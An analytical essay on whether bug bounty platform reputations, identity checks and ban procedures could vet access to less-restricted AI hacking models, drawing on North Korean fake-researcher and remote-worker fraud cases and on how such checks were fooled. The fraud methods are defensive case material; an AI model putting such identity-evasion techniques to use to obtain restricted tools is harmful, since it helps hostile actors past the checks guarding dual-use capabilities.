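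Thresholds meant to exclude people with little skill also exclude people who don't have much time to hack. Nearly half of Bugcrowd's respondents hack for fewer than 14 hours a week. Bugcrowd's rule for private programs, which requires a serious finding in the past 90 days, would shut out an excellent hunter who had just taken four months off to look after a baby. A developer could avoid this by looking at a longer period.

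A citizenship rule is the bluntest way to screen hunters. Limiting a program to Americans would have excluded about 80% of the hunters in HackerOne's 2018 figures. The true share may be higher, since a reader's comment on *An Examination of the Bug Bounty Marketplace* (Schneier, 2022) relays figures from Ellis and Stevens that put only 11% of HackerOne's registered hackers in the United States in 2019. Admitting all five countries of the Five Eyes alliance would still have excluded roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of hunters. In the 2018 figures, the United States and Britain made up 24%, and Canada, Australia and New Zealand can't have added more than about 4% each, because Britain was in the top five with 4%.

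The table models 1,000 hypothetical hunters going through all five gates, assuming a client requires Clear status and US citizenship. Each percentage applies to the hunters who passed the previous gate.

| Gate | Share excluded | Where the number comes from | Hunters left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum age of 18 | 3% | Measured: Bugcrowd, 2026 | 970 |
| Document check | 5% | Illustrative | 922 |
| Clear's score and earnings thresholds | 85% | Illustrative, guided by the 2018 earnings figures | 138 |
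| Background check | 10% | Illustrative | 124 |
| US citizens only | 80% | Measured by country, not passport: HackerOne, 2018 | 25 |

The total is a rough estimate because the measured numbers come from different platforms and years, and the gates aren't independent. For example, if Americans are more likely than others to reach the thresholds, more than 25 hunters would remain.

The order of importance is more reliable. Doubling the illustrative failure rates for both the document check and the background check lowers the final number only from 25 to 21. Dropping the citizenship rule raises it to 124. Keeping that rule but replacing Clear's thresholds with a score requirement that half the hunters can meet raises it to 83. A developer that worries about excluding honest people should look first at its score and citizenship rules. The document check probably wrongly rejects fewer people,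 though it matters a great deal to those it does reject.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offered their models in Bugcrowd's ten leading countries in 2025. Most hunters could therefore use a less restricted model if the developers relied on a platform's checks and didn't add a citizenship rule.

### Hunters and other defenders

The usual alternatives to a platform record are affiliation with a company, a professional certificate or public work such as a conference talk, but each would exclude many hunters. Only 31% of Bugcrowd's respondents invest in certifications to keep their skills sharp, and 28% attend events. Some of the rest may hold an old certificate, but most of them probably have neither a certificate nor a conference talk.

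These alternatives also cost money. Training was too expensive for some of the people Fulton and colleagues interviewed in rich countries, and it is presumably a bigger obstacle in Nepal or Kenya. Conferences add the cost of travel and visas, and some people also risk harassment there. One interviewee had heard from friends about women being stalked at hotels during security events.

In most bug bounty programs, a student in Dhaka can test the same website as a consultant in London and earn the same bounty. According to Dark Reading, the top hunters in India earned about 16 times the median salary of a local software developer. This is good evidence that bounties attract very capable people whom employers elsewhere have overlooked. An AI developer that accepted platform records as proof of skill would reach many of them.

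Offering AI security tools through bug bounty platforms would mainly reach people who test web applications. When YesWeHack asked hunters what they were comfortable testing, 98% chose web applications, 20% open-source software and source code review, 9% desktop software and 8% hardware. The most capable AI models find flaws in operating systems and browsers, and the people who maintain that kind of software may never have sent a bounty report.

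Many of those maintainers are volunteers. *Bug Bounties and FOSS*, published by the Sovereign Tech Agency, which the German government set up to support open-source software, discusses projects that depend on one person and hobby projects that come last when their maintainers are busy. These maintainers need help finding and fixing flaws at least as much as successful hunters do, but are unlikely to spend evenings building a HackerOne score to get it. The same goes for a hospital's incident responder, whose best work is confidential and so earns no points on bug bounty platforms.

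Relying only on platforms could also reduce women's share of the people who get access. ASIS International's *Is Cybersecurity a Welcoming Career?* reports that women made up 16% of the 16,029 respondents to a 2025 workforce survey by ISC2, a professional association. That is about three times their share among Bugcrowd's hunters. The two surveys recruited people differently, but the gap is large enough to take seriously.

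A record on a bug bounty platform works best as one of several ways to qualify for access to AI security tools. A software maintainer could instead point to years of published fixes, and a hospital could confirm that an incident responder works there.

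## State operatives and false identities

Governments also want tools that find and exploit flaws, and an intelligence service can have an operative apply for them under a false name. Most documented cases of this kind of deception involve North Korea. Its operatives have posed as security researchers, and its IT workers have taken remote jobs abroad under other people's names.

A platform that vouches for hunters faces four different threats:

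- a *forged identity*, which the applicant has invented or has stolen from someone who doesn't know about it
- a *lent identity*, whose real owner cooperates, usually for a share of the money
- a *real person working for a state*, who applies under their own name
- a *stolen account*, which belongs to an honest hunter

There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of a North Korean operative with an account on a bug bounty platform. This is only weak evidence that no operatives have accounts, because platforms keep disciplinary actions private and a careful operative would look like any other bug hunter. The closest evidence comes from social media, remote hiring and one suspicious bounty.

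### Researchers who didn't exist

In January 2021, Google exposed several fake security researchers. Weidemann (2021), in *New campaign targeting security researchers*, attributed them to a North Korean government-backed group. The operatives ran a research blog and ten Twitter accounts, using the accounts to praise and share each other's work. Real researchers wrote guest posts for the blog without knowing who ran it. After contacting a target, the operatives suggested working together and sent a code project containing malware.

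The only check these personas had to pass was the judgment of other researchers, and they passed it for several months. YouTube viewers noticed that a video of a supposed exploit was fake, and the group used another of its accounts to insist it was real. Google doesn't say what first led it to the group. The same operatives later created a fake security company with its own website and social media profiles, according to The Record.

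Google's *Active North Korean campaign targeting security researchers* (2023) described a second campaign, probably by the same people. One operative chatted with a researcher for months before sending a file that exploited an unknown flaw in popular software. The group had also published a useful software analysis tool that could secretly download and run the attackers' code. It had been public for about a year when Google warned about it.

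Rekt News' *The Impersonator*, an anonymous and heated account, describes a longer-lived persona, Nick Franklin, who published quick analyses of cryptocurrency thefts for more than a year. In March 2025 Franklin sent Anton Bukov, a co-founder of the crypto company 1inch, a program disguised as a security report. Bukov became suspicious because a report should have been an ordinary document. Franklin claimed that someone had hacked his accounts, but an honest researcher with a stolen account would say the same. Investigators then linked a cryptocurrency address Franklin had used to the $50 million theft from Radiant Capital in October 2024. *1inch-analysis.app*, a technical analysis of the program, also attributes it to North Korea, although the attackers' download links had disappeared before the analyst could inspect the final malware.

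These personas built their reputations mostly by explaining flaws that other people had already made public. Earning a bug bounty score requires reporting new flaws, but a state that collects flaws for espionage could spare a few to report.

### A suspicious bounty at Sophos

On March 21, 2022, a pseudonymous researcher reported a way to take over firewalls made by the security company Sophos, which paid them $20,000. The researcher claimed to be in Japan, but their device's network address pointed to China.

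Three days later, Sophos found that attackers had been using the same flaw before the report arrived. Their targets included a government department and an organization linked to Tibet, which fits Chinese foreign policy. Sophos' *Pacific Rim timeline* heads the episode "Double-dipping?", and the question mark is fair because the researcher may have worked with the attackers or found the flaw independently. Sophos doesn't say whether a bug bounty platform handled the report or whether anyone checked the researcher's identity.

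If the researcher was connected to the attackers, the case weakens the argument that attackers would have to give up too much to build a good record. An attacker who reports a fresh flaw gives up the chance to use it, but loses much less by reporting one that has already served its purpose and that defenders may soon discover anyway. That report still earns money and points.

Sophos had received another oddly timed report in April 2020, one day before a large attack on the same product. The report came from a device in Chengdu, where Sophos later located much of the attackers' activity. But the report concerned a different flaw, and its author had a long record of helpful reports to Sophos and others, so Sophos has low confidence in any connection.

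A security expert in Chengdu might report flaws honestly, work for the state, or do both. Risky Business' *How China's cyber ecosystem feeds off its superstar hackers* discusses a study by Eugenio Benincasa of ETH Zurich that links Chinese hacking contests and bug bounties to the country's espionage programs. Benincasa found that China relies heavily on "a handful" of researchers to find flaws. Any of them could presumably show a genuine passport and an excellent record.

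### False names in remote hiring

Employers often check applicants more thoroughly than bug bounty platforms do, and North Korean workers have still passed. KnowBe4, a security training company, hired one as a software engineer in 2024. Sjouwerman (2024), in *How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us*, reports that the applicant passed four video interviews, a background check and reference checks. The name belonged to a real American, so the background check covered that person's history and found nothing wrong. The photograph was a stock picture altered with AI.

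The new employee had passed KnowBe4's entire hiring process, but the employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. The company's security software raised the first alerts at 9:55 p.m. on July 15, and staff isolated the laptop about 25 minutes later.

In other cases the owner of the identity helped. From about September 2019 to November 2022, three American men let overseas workers, who were probably North Korean, apply for jobs in the men's names. One was an active-duty soldier. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three sentenced for facilitating computer access in North Korean sanctions evasion scheme*, the men helped the workers pass video interviews, drug tests and fingerprinting. They pleaded guilty three years after the scheme ended, and the department doesn't say what exposed it.

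A larger operation used the stolen identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at over 100 companies between about 2021 and October 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme*. From January to April 2024, one worker had unauthorized access to the files of a California defense contractor that develops AI-powered equipment, and stole export-controlled data. Investigators searched the organizers' sites in October 2024, about six months after that access ended.

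The case of Erick Prince shows what can go wrong when an intermediary vouches for people. His company supplied "certified" IT workers to American businesses from about June 2020 to August 2024. Prince knew that the workers were abroad and using false or stolen identities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Nationwide Actions to Combat Illicit North Korean Government Revenue*.

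In the other case, the intermediary, a staffing firm, says it was deceived. Canadian HR Reporter's *Suspected North Korean operatives worked for B.C. government* (2026) describes a CBC investigation of four programmers the firm supplied between 2023 and 2025 to work on British Columbia's business registry. The first, who used the name Kevin Zhang, had an online profile containing two fake Chinese passports whose photographs didn't match the headshot on his résumé website. He recommended the other three as former colleagues. The province's interview would have lasted 30 minutes and focused on technical skill.

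Email records show that the four kept changing their bank details. Several private investigators were already tracking Zhang, but each had a different part of the evidence. CBC reported its findings in November 2026, about three years after the first hire.

Some forgeries are crude. IntelFusions' *North Korean fake workers move into healthcare and sales* (2026) reports that the security company Huntress investigated five suspected North Korean workers that year. Two had submitted photographs of Chinese identity cards with identical damage on the back, because both pictures showed the same card. In a healthcare case, three employees' login activity over six months peaked at nine in the morning, Pyongyang time.

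In October 2026, South Korean police disclosed the country's first known case of a suspected North Korean IT worker at a South Korean firm. Park (2026), in *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm*, reports that police detected the worker in 2025 but does not say how, or how long the worker had held the job.

The closest parallel to a rented hunter account comes from freelance sites such as Upwork. Heiner's *From North Korean IT Workers to IT Recruiters* describes operatives who recruit people to open accounts, pass the identity check and hand over control, usually for 20% of the earnings. Some recruits seem not to know whom they are helping. In one case from September 2024, Upwork blocked the account after the operative had worked on it for at least 19 hours.

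### Which checks help against which threat

The table compares the four threats with the checks that bug bounty platforms and AI developers already use, or could adopt.

| Threat | Checks most likely to help | Checks that do little |
|---|---|---|
| Forged identity | Live comparison of face and document; search for reused documents; matching names on tax and bank records | Background check on a stolen name |
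| Lent identity | Fresh selfies at later dates; login locations and hours; changes in payment details | First document check; background check on the lender |
| Real person working for a state | Nationality rules; session monitoring | Document check; background check; reputation score |
| Stolen account | Hardware keys; a new selfie before sensitive access | Anything the real owner passed earlier, including the score |

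Bugcrowd blocks reused identity documents, including those of banned hunters. It also forbids users from having someone else complete the identity check, but this does little to stop a passport's real owner from passing the check and then giving the account to someone else.

Stolen accounts are a concern for platforms. Bugcrowd made multi-factor authentication mandatory for hunters after learning that login details had leaked from other bug bounty platforms, according to Holler in *Bugcrowd Security Update*.

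A nationality rule is the only check in the table that would routinely stop a state's own experts when they apply, though it fails if the state recruits someone of another nationality.

### How many would get through

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for a less restricted model and 50 of them are hostile. If an identity check catches 60% of the hostile applicants and wrongly rejects 2% of the honest ones, it stops 30 hostile people and lets 20 through. It also rejects 199 of the 9,950 honest applicants, so about 87% of the people it rejects are honest.

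The developer then adds a background check that, used alone, would have the same error rates. If the two checks were independent, the second would catch 60% of the remaining 20, leaving eight. It would also reject another 195 honest people.

But a background check searches the record of whatever name the identity check accepted, so an applicant with a convincing stolen or lent identity is likely to pass both. Suppose the identity check has already stopped 28 of the 30 hostile people the background check can catch. The background check then catches only two more. We assume that honest people's failures at the two checks are unrelated, so the number of honest people the background check rejects stays the same.

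| Checks used | Hostile applicants approved | Honest applicants rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 |
| Identity check | 20 | 199 |
| Identity check and an independent second check | 8 | 394 |
| Identity check and a background check on the same name | 18 | 394 |

The first check rejects about seven honest people for each hostile one it stops. An independent second check rejects about 16, and one that overlaps with the first rejects about 98. A vendor could truthfully advertise that the overlapping background check catches 60% of hostile applicants, even though it is nearly useless after the first check. An AI developer should ask how many hostile applicants a check catches among those who have already passed the others.

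Several checks in the hiring cases overlapped. KnowBe4's background check relied on the stolen name. In British Columbia, Zhang and the people he recommended belonged to the same suspected operation. Nisos' *DPRK employment fraud operation* describes a group of operatives who gave each other references and confirmed each other's past jobs. *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the group also used AI in interviews. An employer would have learned less from more references or another remote interview than it might have thought.

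The calculation also assumes that the hostile applicants have separate aims. If they all work for one intelligence service, that service may need only one approved account. If each attempt is independent, a service that sends five operatives has a 92% chance of getting at least one past a check that catches 60% of them. If the check catches 90%, the chance is still 41%.

### What a failed check still achieves

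Supporters of these checks reply that they make an attack require more effort and leave evidence even when an attacker passes. The cases partly support both points.

Borrowing identities has cost little. The three Americans who lent theirs received at least $59,000 between them, less than 5% of the about $1.28 million in salaries. The recruits Heiner describes get 20%. Such payments might deter criminals with thin profit margins, but probably not an intelligence service that wants a model for writing exploits.

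The helpers take a much larger risk. One of the three Americans earned at least $3,450, and a court ordered him to forfeit $681,926. The two organizers of the larger operation were sentenced to nine years and to seven years and eight months. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian who sold stolen identities that overseas workers used at 40 US companies, was sentenced to five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in ‘Laptop Farm’ Scheme That Generated Income*. Penalties like these should make willing helpers harder to find, at least in places where the police will act.

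Evidence has clearly helped the police. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes* counts eight sentences in five months for people who hosted laptops for such workers. Park reported that in October 2026 US authorities announced searches of more than 40 suspected sites in Texas, where they seized about 187 devices. But prosecutors mostly reach the helpers, and eight other defendants in the case of the 80 stolen identities were still at large in April 2026.

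Access to an AI model would leave fewer physical traces than a job, because nobody has to ship a company laptop to a house that the police can search. Investigators would depend more on login records, payments and identity documents. These could still lead to whoever lent an account, but investigators couldn't take back an exploit that the operative had already copied.

The damage from a failed check depends on how much a new account can do before anyone notices. KnowBe4 starts new employees in a restricted area with no access to its production systems, and it lost no data to the operative it hired. *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data* (Zorz, 2026) describes companies where any new account could open sensitive files. An AI developer could restrict newly approved users at first and relax the limits as they build a record. This would limit the damage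 from an operative who acts as quickly as KnowBe4's did, but Nick Franklin kept up the pretense for more than a year before sending the malicious file.

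## Bans, payout disputes and appeals

Platforms' conduct rules mostly cover ordinary offenses, such as publishing a flaw without permission or insulting a client's staff, rather than espionage. If a platform also vouched for hunters to an AI developer, its penalties could determine who keeps access to a hacking model.

### From a coaching message to a ban

HackerOne sets a separate sequence of penalties for each offense, while Bugcrowd adds up severity points across all offenses. One point brings a coaching message, two a warning, three a final warning, four a suspension and five a ban. The table compares Bugcrowd's penalties with those in HackerOne's *Code of Conduct*.

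| First offense | HackerOne | Bugcrowd |
|---|---|---|
| Unprofessional language | Educational message | Coaching message (1 point) |
| Contacting a client outside the platform | First warning | Coaching message (1 point) |
| Using accounts without permission | Educational message | Suspension (4 points) |
| Publishing a reported flaw without permission | Final warning | Suspension (4 points) |
| Extortion | Permanent ban | Suspension (4 points) |
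| Returning under a new account after a ban | Permanent ban | Ban (5 points) |

Both companies can depart from these penalties, and HackerOne describes its own as a minimum, so it could immediately ban a hunter who steals data. Even so, an AI developer might find it odd that HackerOne's standard penalties protect clients' secrets more firmly than their customers' data. A hunter who publishes flaws without approval is permanently banned at the second offense. Dumping a client's database counts as unsafe testing, which leads to a permanent ban only at the sixth.

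YesWeHack gives each hunter seven points and deducts some for each offense, according to *The Disclosure Gap* (binreaper, 2026), a critical comparison by a pseudonymous hunter. It deducts five points for revealing confidential information, and a hunter with two left gets a one-month suspension. Extortion leads to the loss of all seven points and a permanent ban.

Under Intigriti's *Community Code of Conduct*, a community board decides penalties case by case, considering the hunter's intent, the damage and any earlier violations. It can issue a warning or restrict the hunter's invitations, payments or use of the platform. It can also punish hunters for conduct on other platforms.

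Hunters can lose money as well as access. Bugcrowd's penalties include forfeiting payment for flaws already found, and HackerOne can withhold a reward when a hunter breaks its disclosure rules. Intigriti still processes reports submitted before it restricted a hunter's payments, unless those reports caused the violation.

Some offenses expire. HackerOne normally disregards a warning after 12 months. Bugcrowd does the same with one- and two-point offenses but counts four- and five-point offenses forever. Its rules give no expiry date for the three-point offense, which is threatening to disclose a flaw.

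### Who decides, and who reviews the decision

HackerOne's Mediation team handles both disputes over reports and complaints about conduct. According to HackerOne, the team reads the complaint, the reports involved and the hunter's history, then chooses a penalty. HackerOne promises to speak to everyone involved "where appropriate". Its code of conduct sets out no appeal process and leaves enforcement to the company's "sole discretion". Clients can also ban a hunter from their own programs, and the hunter gets an email about the ban, according to HackerOne's *Banning Hackers*.

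Bugcrowd tells hunters why it has banned them, but treats its decisions as final. After a full year, a banned hunter can ask for a reinstatement review, which Bugcrowd may refuse.

Intigriti has the most developed appeal process. A hunter can appeal every 30 days, and "if requested or needed", outside experts from the University of Leuven decide the case. But a penalty is reversed only if it was disproportionate or the hunter's behavior has changed drastically. A hunter who did nothing wrong would have to argue that any penalty was disproportionate. Intigriti also reserves the right to close accounts at its sole discretion, and its terms override the code of conduct where they conflict.

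None of these three codes entitles the accused hunter to a copy of the evidence. No platform seems to publish regular counts of its bans or successful appeals.

### Identity checks make bans harder to escape

Before platforms required identity checks, cheaters could open new accounts under other names, and wrongly banned hunters could use the same unofficial method to return.

Bugcrowd now blocks documents linked to banned accounts, which for most people is nearly the same as banning the person. Someone with two nationalities might try a second passport, and anyone could eventually try a renewed one. Bugcrowd could catch them by also comparing names and dates of birth, as Bugbop does with its one-way codes.

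Mistakes have therefore become more expensive, because a wrongly banned hunter now depends on the appeal process, and Bugcrowd has kept the one-year wait.

### Valve and Vasily Kravets

In June 2019 the researcher Vasily Kravets used HackerOne to report a flaw in Steam, Valve's software for buying and playing games. A program with ordinary rights on a Windows computer could use the flaw to take full control of the machine. HackerOne's staff rejected the report because Valve's rules excluded attacks that required placing files on the user's computer. Kravets objected, and another analyst confirmed the flaw and passed it to Valve. In July Kravets learned that the report had again been marked "not applicable".

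HackerOne told Kravets he could not publish a Steam flaw. He published it anyway in August, and Valve banned him from its program, although he could still use the rest of HackerOne. He could no longer report flaws to Valve through the program, so he published a second Steam flaw.

Valve changed its rules to cover such attacks and admitted that rejecting the first report was a mistake. It said the exclusion was meant only for cases where Steam launched malware already on the computer, and that someone had read it too broadly. It declined to discuss the status of the researcher's account.

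Kravets broke a sensible rule, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. But HackerOne's position was hard to defend, since publishing the report would do little harm unless it described a real problem, in which case the rejection was wrong. Keeping rejected reports secret makes sense mainly as a precaution against mistaken rejections, so a platform that requires secrecy also needs a reliable way to correct those mistakes.

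### Silence without a deadline

Researchers who report flaws without a platform usually set a deadline. Google's Project Zero gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw, and the American coordination center CERT/CC gives them 45. Bug bounty contracts often have no deadline.

binreaper found only one platform, HackerOne, that gives hunters any right to publish without the client's consent. Under its standard setting, a hunter may publish after 180 days if the client can't or won't give a timeline. The right doesn't extend to private programs, and HackerOne lets a client's own policy override its disclosure guidelines. Intigriti requires the client's consent and its own. YesWeHack has no procedure for requesting publication, and hunters must delete their own reports when a program ends. Zerocopter, a Dutch platform, ends the duty of confidentiality five years after the contract does.

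The lawyer Kendra Albert argued in a 2025 talk, *Everything Old Is New Again*, that these contracts undo an old compromise, in which researchers agreed to keep flaws secret for a while so that companies could fix them, but could publish if the companies did nothing. Schneier (2025) agreed in *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* and repeated a point from 2007, that private reporting works only while publication remains a threat. Albert also argued that companies can't always enforce such clauses under contract law. That argument may help a hunter in court, but a platform can still close the hunter's account.

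Bugcrowd banned the researcher Adrian Bednarek in 2019, the day after he described an unfixed flaw in the password manager LastPass to a Washington Post reporter, according to CyberScoop's *Password manager report gets researcher booted from Bugcrowd*. He had already reported the flaw through Bugcrowd, which told him that someone else had reported it first. LastPass released a patch on the day his company published its research, and said the affected application accounted for less than 0.2% of use. Bednarek conceded that he had broken the rules but considered them too broad. Bugcrowd said it was happy to discuss reinstating him.

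Jonathan Leitschuh found a flaw affecting millions of Mac users of the video service Zoom. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd on condition that he sign a nondisclosure agreement. He turned it down, which left him free to publish. He waited 90 days before doing so, and Zoom fixed the flaw after the bad press, according to an article quoted on the link blog dotat.at. Hunters who depend on bounties for income are less free to refuse them.

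Platforms defend secrecy by saying it brings in clients who would otherwise have no program. In 2017, Palant, a security researcher, complained that private programs spare companies any publicity about badly insecure products. A Bugcrowd manager replied that most of its clients would not run a bounty without a managed service. That is a fair reason to keep reports secret while a company fixes the flaw, but not to keep them secret forever.

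### Two disputes from 2026

In *Help with bugcrowed* (2026), an anonymous hunter describes a dispute that began with an email viewer anyone could open without logging in. It showed every email a company sent, including those with password reset tokens. The hunter asked Bugcrowd to raise the severity from P3 to P1 and learned that an engineer would look at it. About three hours later, three staff members closed all four of the hunter's open reports as "not applicable" within 12 minutes, although the reports concerned two unrelated programs.

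A week later Bugcrowd suspended the account for 30 days, citing "AI-assisted findings" and a high rejection rate. The hunter admitted using AI but claimed to have tested every finding and to have an accuracy of about 95%. Bugcrowd declined to reopen any of the reports. After the suspension, the hunter found that all the flaws could still be exploited.

Bugcrowd doesn't appear to have replied publicly, so this is only the hunter's account. The two sides' figures can both be right, because reports marked "not applicable" don't count toward Bugcrowd's accuracy score. The stated reason is harder to assess because Bugcrowd's table of offenses has no entry for AI-assisted findings, though the company can also punish violations the table doesn't list. The hunter couldn't tell whether the offense was using AI, sending weak reports or something else, so couldn't answer the charge properly.

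In 2026, the chipmaker AMD denied a $10,000 bounty to a researcher called Paul, who had found that an attacker able to intercept the internet traffic of AMD's automatic updater could run code on other people's computers. TechRadar's *AMD denies researcher $10,000 bug bounty reward* reported that AMD also imposed an extended embargo and later changed its disclosure rules. Other researchers objected that the new policy discouraged transparency.

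### How HackerOne mediates

A hunter who disagrees with a client's verdict or payment can ask HackerOne's Mediation team for help. The team emails the client and asks it to try to resolve the problem within three business days. If that fails, the team reviews the report and decides how strongly to press the client. According to HackerOne's *Hacker Mediation*, the team won't take a dispute over a report that closed more than three months ago, and it has less influence over programs that handle their own triage. HackerOne can also pay a hunter from its own Make It Right fund. HackerOne's terms require hunters to work with the team before they pursue any other remedy.

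Only hunters with a Signal above zero can request mediation. If a newcomer's first four reports end as one resolved and three "Not Applicable", their Signal is −2 and they cannot request it. If one of those three rejections was wrong, their Signal should have been 1, so the wrong rejection itself prevents them from requesting mediation to challenge it.

No published survey of hunters seems to cover mediation specifically. In the closest one, Akgul and colleagues found that communication problems, including unresponsive programs and disputes, were hunters' biggest challenge.

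In TechTarget's 2022 article *Researchers criticize HackerOne over triage, mediation woes*, bug hunter Tommy DeVoss, who had earned more than $2 million on HackerOne, called its mediation historically "worthless", though he saw signs of improvement. Another hunter, John Jackson, had asked Ford to let him publish a flaw it had already fixed, and got no answer. He accused HackerOne of breaking its own 180-day rule and banning him from Ford's program. TechTarget noted that other researchers reported good experiences.

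HackerOne's security chief, Chris Evans, replied that hunters had won 74% of valid mediation requests that year and the year before. Both accounts can be true, because the figure leaves out requests that HackerOne considered invalid. If hunters made 1,000 requests and HackerOne accepted 300 as valid, a 74% success rate would mean 222 wins, or 22% of all requests. Evans also said that the Make It Right fund had paid $38,650 so far in 2022. That would cover about 40 reports at HackerOne's recent average payout.

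### The client pays the judge

Katie Moussouris, a former HackerOne executive who now advises companies on bug bounties, told TechTarget that it was misleading to call any platform's dispute process "mediation", because a platform is unlikely to stand up to its own customers. Those customers pay the platform, while the hunter may go unpaid for work on the disputed report.

Hunters can also be sent back and forth between a company and HackerOne. In *Redirecting bug bounty / vulnerability report disputes to HackerOne (reply template)*, GitLab declines second reviews and refers unhappy hunters to HackerOne's mediation. HackerOne can then press for a different result, but its guide describes persuading clients rather than overruling them.

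Platforms reply that they need both clients and hunters. Immunefi, a platform for cryptocurrency projects, argues in *Mediation* that being even-handed is always in its interest because it wants both to keep using it. HackerOne tells clients in *Navigating Hacker Mediations* that programs known for fair treatment attract better hunters. In 2020 HackerOne also dropped a client, the mobile voting company Voatz, over Voatz's treatment of researchers, according to Biometric Update's *HackerOne divorces itself from Voatz following months of disputes with researchers*. Voatz blamed the split on a small group who believed it had reported a researcher to the FBI, which it denied.

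The argument is strongest for top hunters. A platform would notice if one of its top 100 earners left, because that small group finds so many of the valuable flaws. DeVoss told TechTarget that HackerOne generally solved his own problems "because of who I am". A platform would hardly notice if one beginner among a million accounts left, whereas it loses a subscription every time a client leaves.

Immunefi suspended a well-known security researcher, who goes by Trust, during a dispute over an unpaid bounty, according to Cointelegraph's *Immunefi suspends TrustSec amid bug bounty dispute*. Trust had refused a smaller goodwill payment because accepting it would have restricted publication. Immunefi did not respond to Cointelegraph.

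If a dispute lasts more than a month, Intigriti can appoint five independent security professionals to hear both sides, but only if the client agrees.

### Do hunters have a legal right to reasons?

European laws give some people the right to an explanation or a human review when a platform acts against them, but each of these laws has a gap that matters to bug bounty hunters.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law permits such a decision under a contract, the person can demand a human review and contest the result. The article doesn't cover bans decided by staff, but it is more likely to cover Bugcrowd's automatic block on a banned person's identity document, at least for hunters in the EU. Hunters anywhere can rely on the GDPR against Intigriti and YesWeHack, because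 both companies are based in the EU.

In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's automatic score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning could apply to a reputation score if an AI developer relied heavily on it to accept or reject applicants.

The EU's platform-to-business rules require platforms to give reasons when they suspend a business user. But the rules cover businesses that sell to consumers, and bug bounty hunters sell to companies. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing most of these rules.

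The EU Platform Work Directive would help more. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account, and it covers self-employed people. If software supported the decision, the worker can also get written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law.

It is unsettled whether bug bounty hunting counts as platform work under the EU's Platform Work Directive, which covers companies that organize paid work and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. Intigriti calls itself a "transaction platform and communication tool" in its terms, and hunters choose their own hours and targets. But platforms also rank hunters, use algorithms to send them invitations, and discipline them. The directive applies only to work done in the EU, so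 it would not help hunters in India, Bangladesh or Egypt.

The EU's Digital Services Act also provides for appeals against account suspensions, but Discord explains that these apply to suspensions over information the user provided. A researcher suspended for testing a forbidden server probably could not appeal under the Act, though one suspended for an abusive comment might be able to.

Most hunters therefore have to rely on their contract, and contracts favor the platform. Under HackerOne's terms, claims about a client's conduct go to that client. Intigriti limits its liability to €1,500, apart from bounties it owes, and claims over bounties expire six months after the report. Hunters who sue Intigriti normally have to do so in Antwerp, even if they live abroad.

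### If a ban also ended access to a model

A hunter banned by one platform can usually keep working on the others. If the ban also ended their access to an AI model, they would lose a tool they use on every platform, so a mistaken ban by one would hurt their work on all the others. Bugcrowd's one-year wait would be especially harmful, since OpenAI went from GPT-5.3-Codex to GPT-6 Cyber in nine months. The threat of losing model access would give hunters another reason to keep quiet about a flaw that a client is hiding.

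An AI developer should therefore ask what a hunter did, not just whether a platform banned them. Extortion, copying customer data and evading a ban are good reasons to withdraw access to a hacking model, but rude messages are not. How serious it is to publish a flaw depends on what the hunter publishes and when. Releasing a working exploit before the flaw is fixed is dangerous, while describing a flaw that the company fixed six months ago is mostly embarrassing for the company.

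The developers' own procedures for security access are not much better than the platforms'. Anthropic makes applicants wait seven days before reapplying, which suits someone who lacked a document better than someone accused of misuse. OpenAI's support staff can't override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. Both companies accept appeals against ordinary account bans, and Anthropic publishes how many it receives and grants. The Chinese AI service Kimi's *Account Suspension and Appeals* offers an email address and a reply "as soon as possible". None of the three companies seems to promise an outside reviewer.

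Existing practice and critics' proposals suggest a minimum standard for any ban that affects access to a model:

- The hunter receives written notice of the rule, the incident and enough of the evidence to answer it.
- A person makes the decision, and somebody else hears the appeal. GitHub already brings in a second reviewer when the first is inclined to reject an appeal against their own decision.
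- The appeal has a deadline, such as the directive's two weeks.
- Outside experts can review a permanent ban, as at Intigriti.
- Confidentiality has a limit, and closing a report as invalid doesn't extend it. binreaper proposes 180 days.
- The platform and the developer publish how many people they ban, how many appeal and how many succeed.

These safeguards need not delay emergency action. If a hunter's account starts attacking a hospital, the developer should cut off access within minutes and hear the appeal afterwards. It could also withhold details of how it detected the attack, since a real attacker would use them to avoid detection. It would still have to tell the hunter which system the account attacked and when, because an honest hunter whose account had been stolen would need those facts to prove the theft.

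## What platforms already do for AI developers

No AI developer appears to let a bug bounty platform decide which hunters may directly use a model with reduced safeguards. But platforms already host bounties on these companies' products and sell them AI red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. One platform, HackerOne, also uses hacking models itself and resells their results. How close each arrangement comes to brokering access depends on who chooses the participants and who prompts the model.

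### Bounties anyone can join

OpenAI has run a security bounty since April 2023 and hosts it on Bugcrowd. It raised the top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 in March 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward* (2025). In November 2026 it raised the ordinary rewards too. Pogorelec reported that a critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, and that the midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws had more than quadrupled on average. OpenAI also introduced five loyalty tiers, with larger bonuses at higher tiers. It doesn't appear to have connected those tiers to Daybreak, so moving up a tier doesn't seem to give hunters access to a better model.

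Anthropic's security bounty, hosted by HackerOne, became public in May 2026 and covers flaws in the company's infrastructure and code. Anthropic requires hunters to open test accounts with their HackerOne email alias and attach their handle to every request. Its staff can then match test traffic to a hunter, much as they could with a gateway, although a thief would leave the handle off. The rules also exclude residents of any country the US government has sanctioned. Read literally, that includes countries under targeted sanctions, where HackerOne can often pay hunters lawfully.

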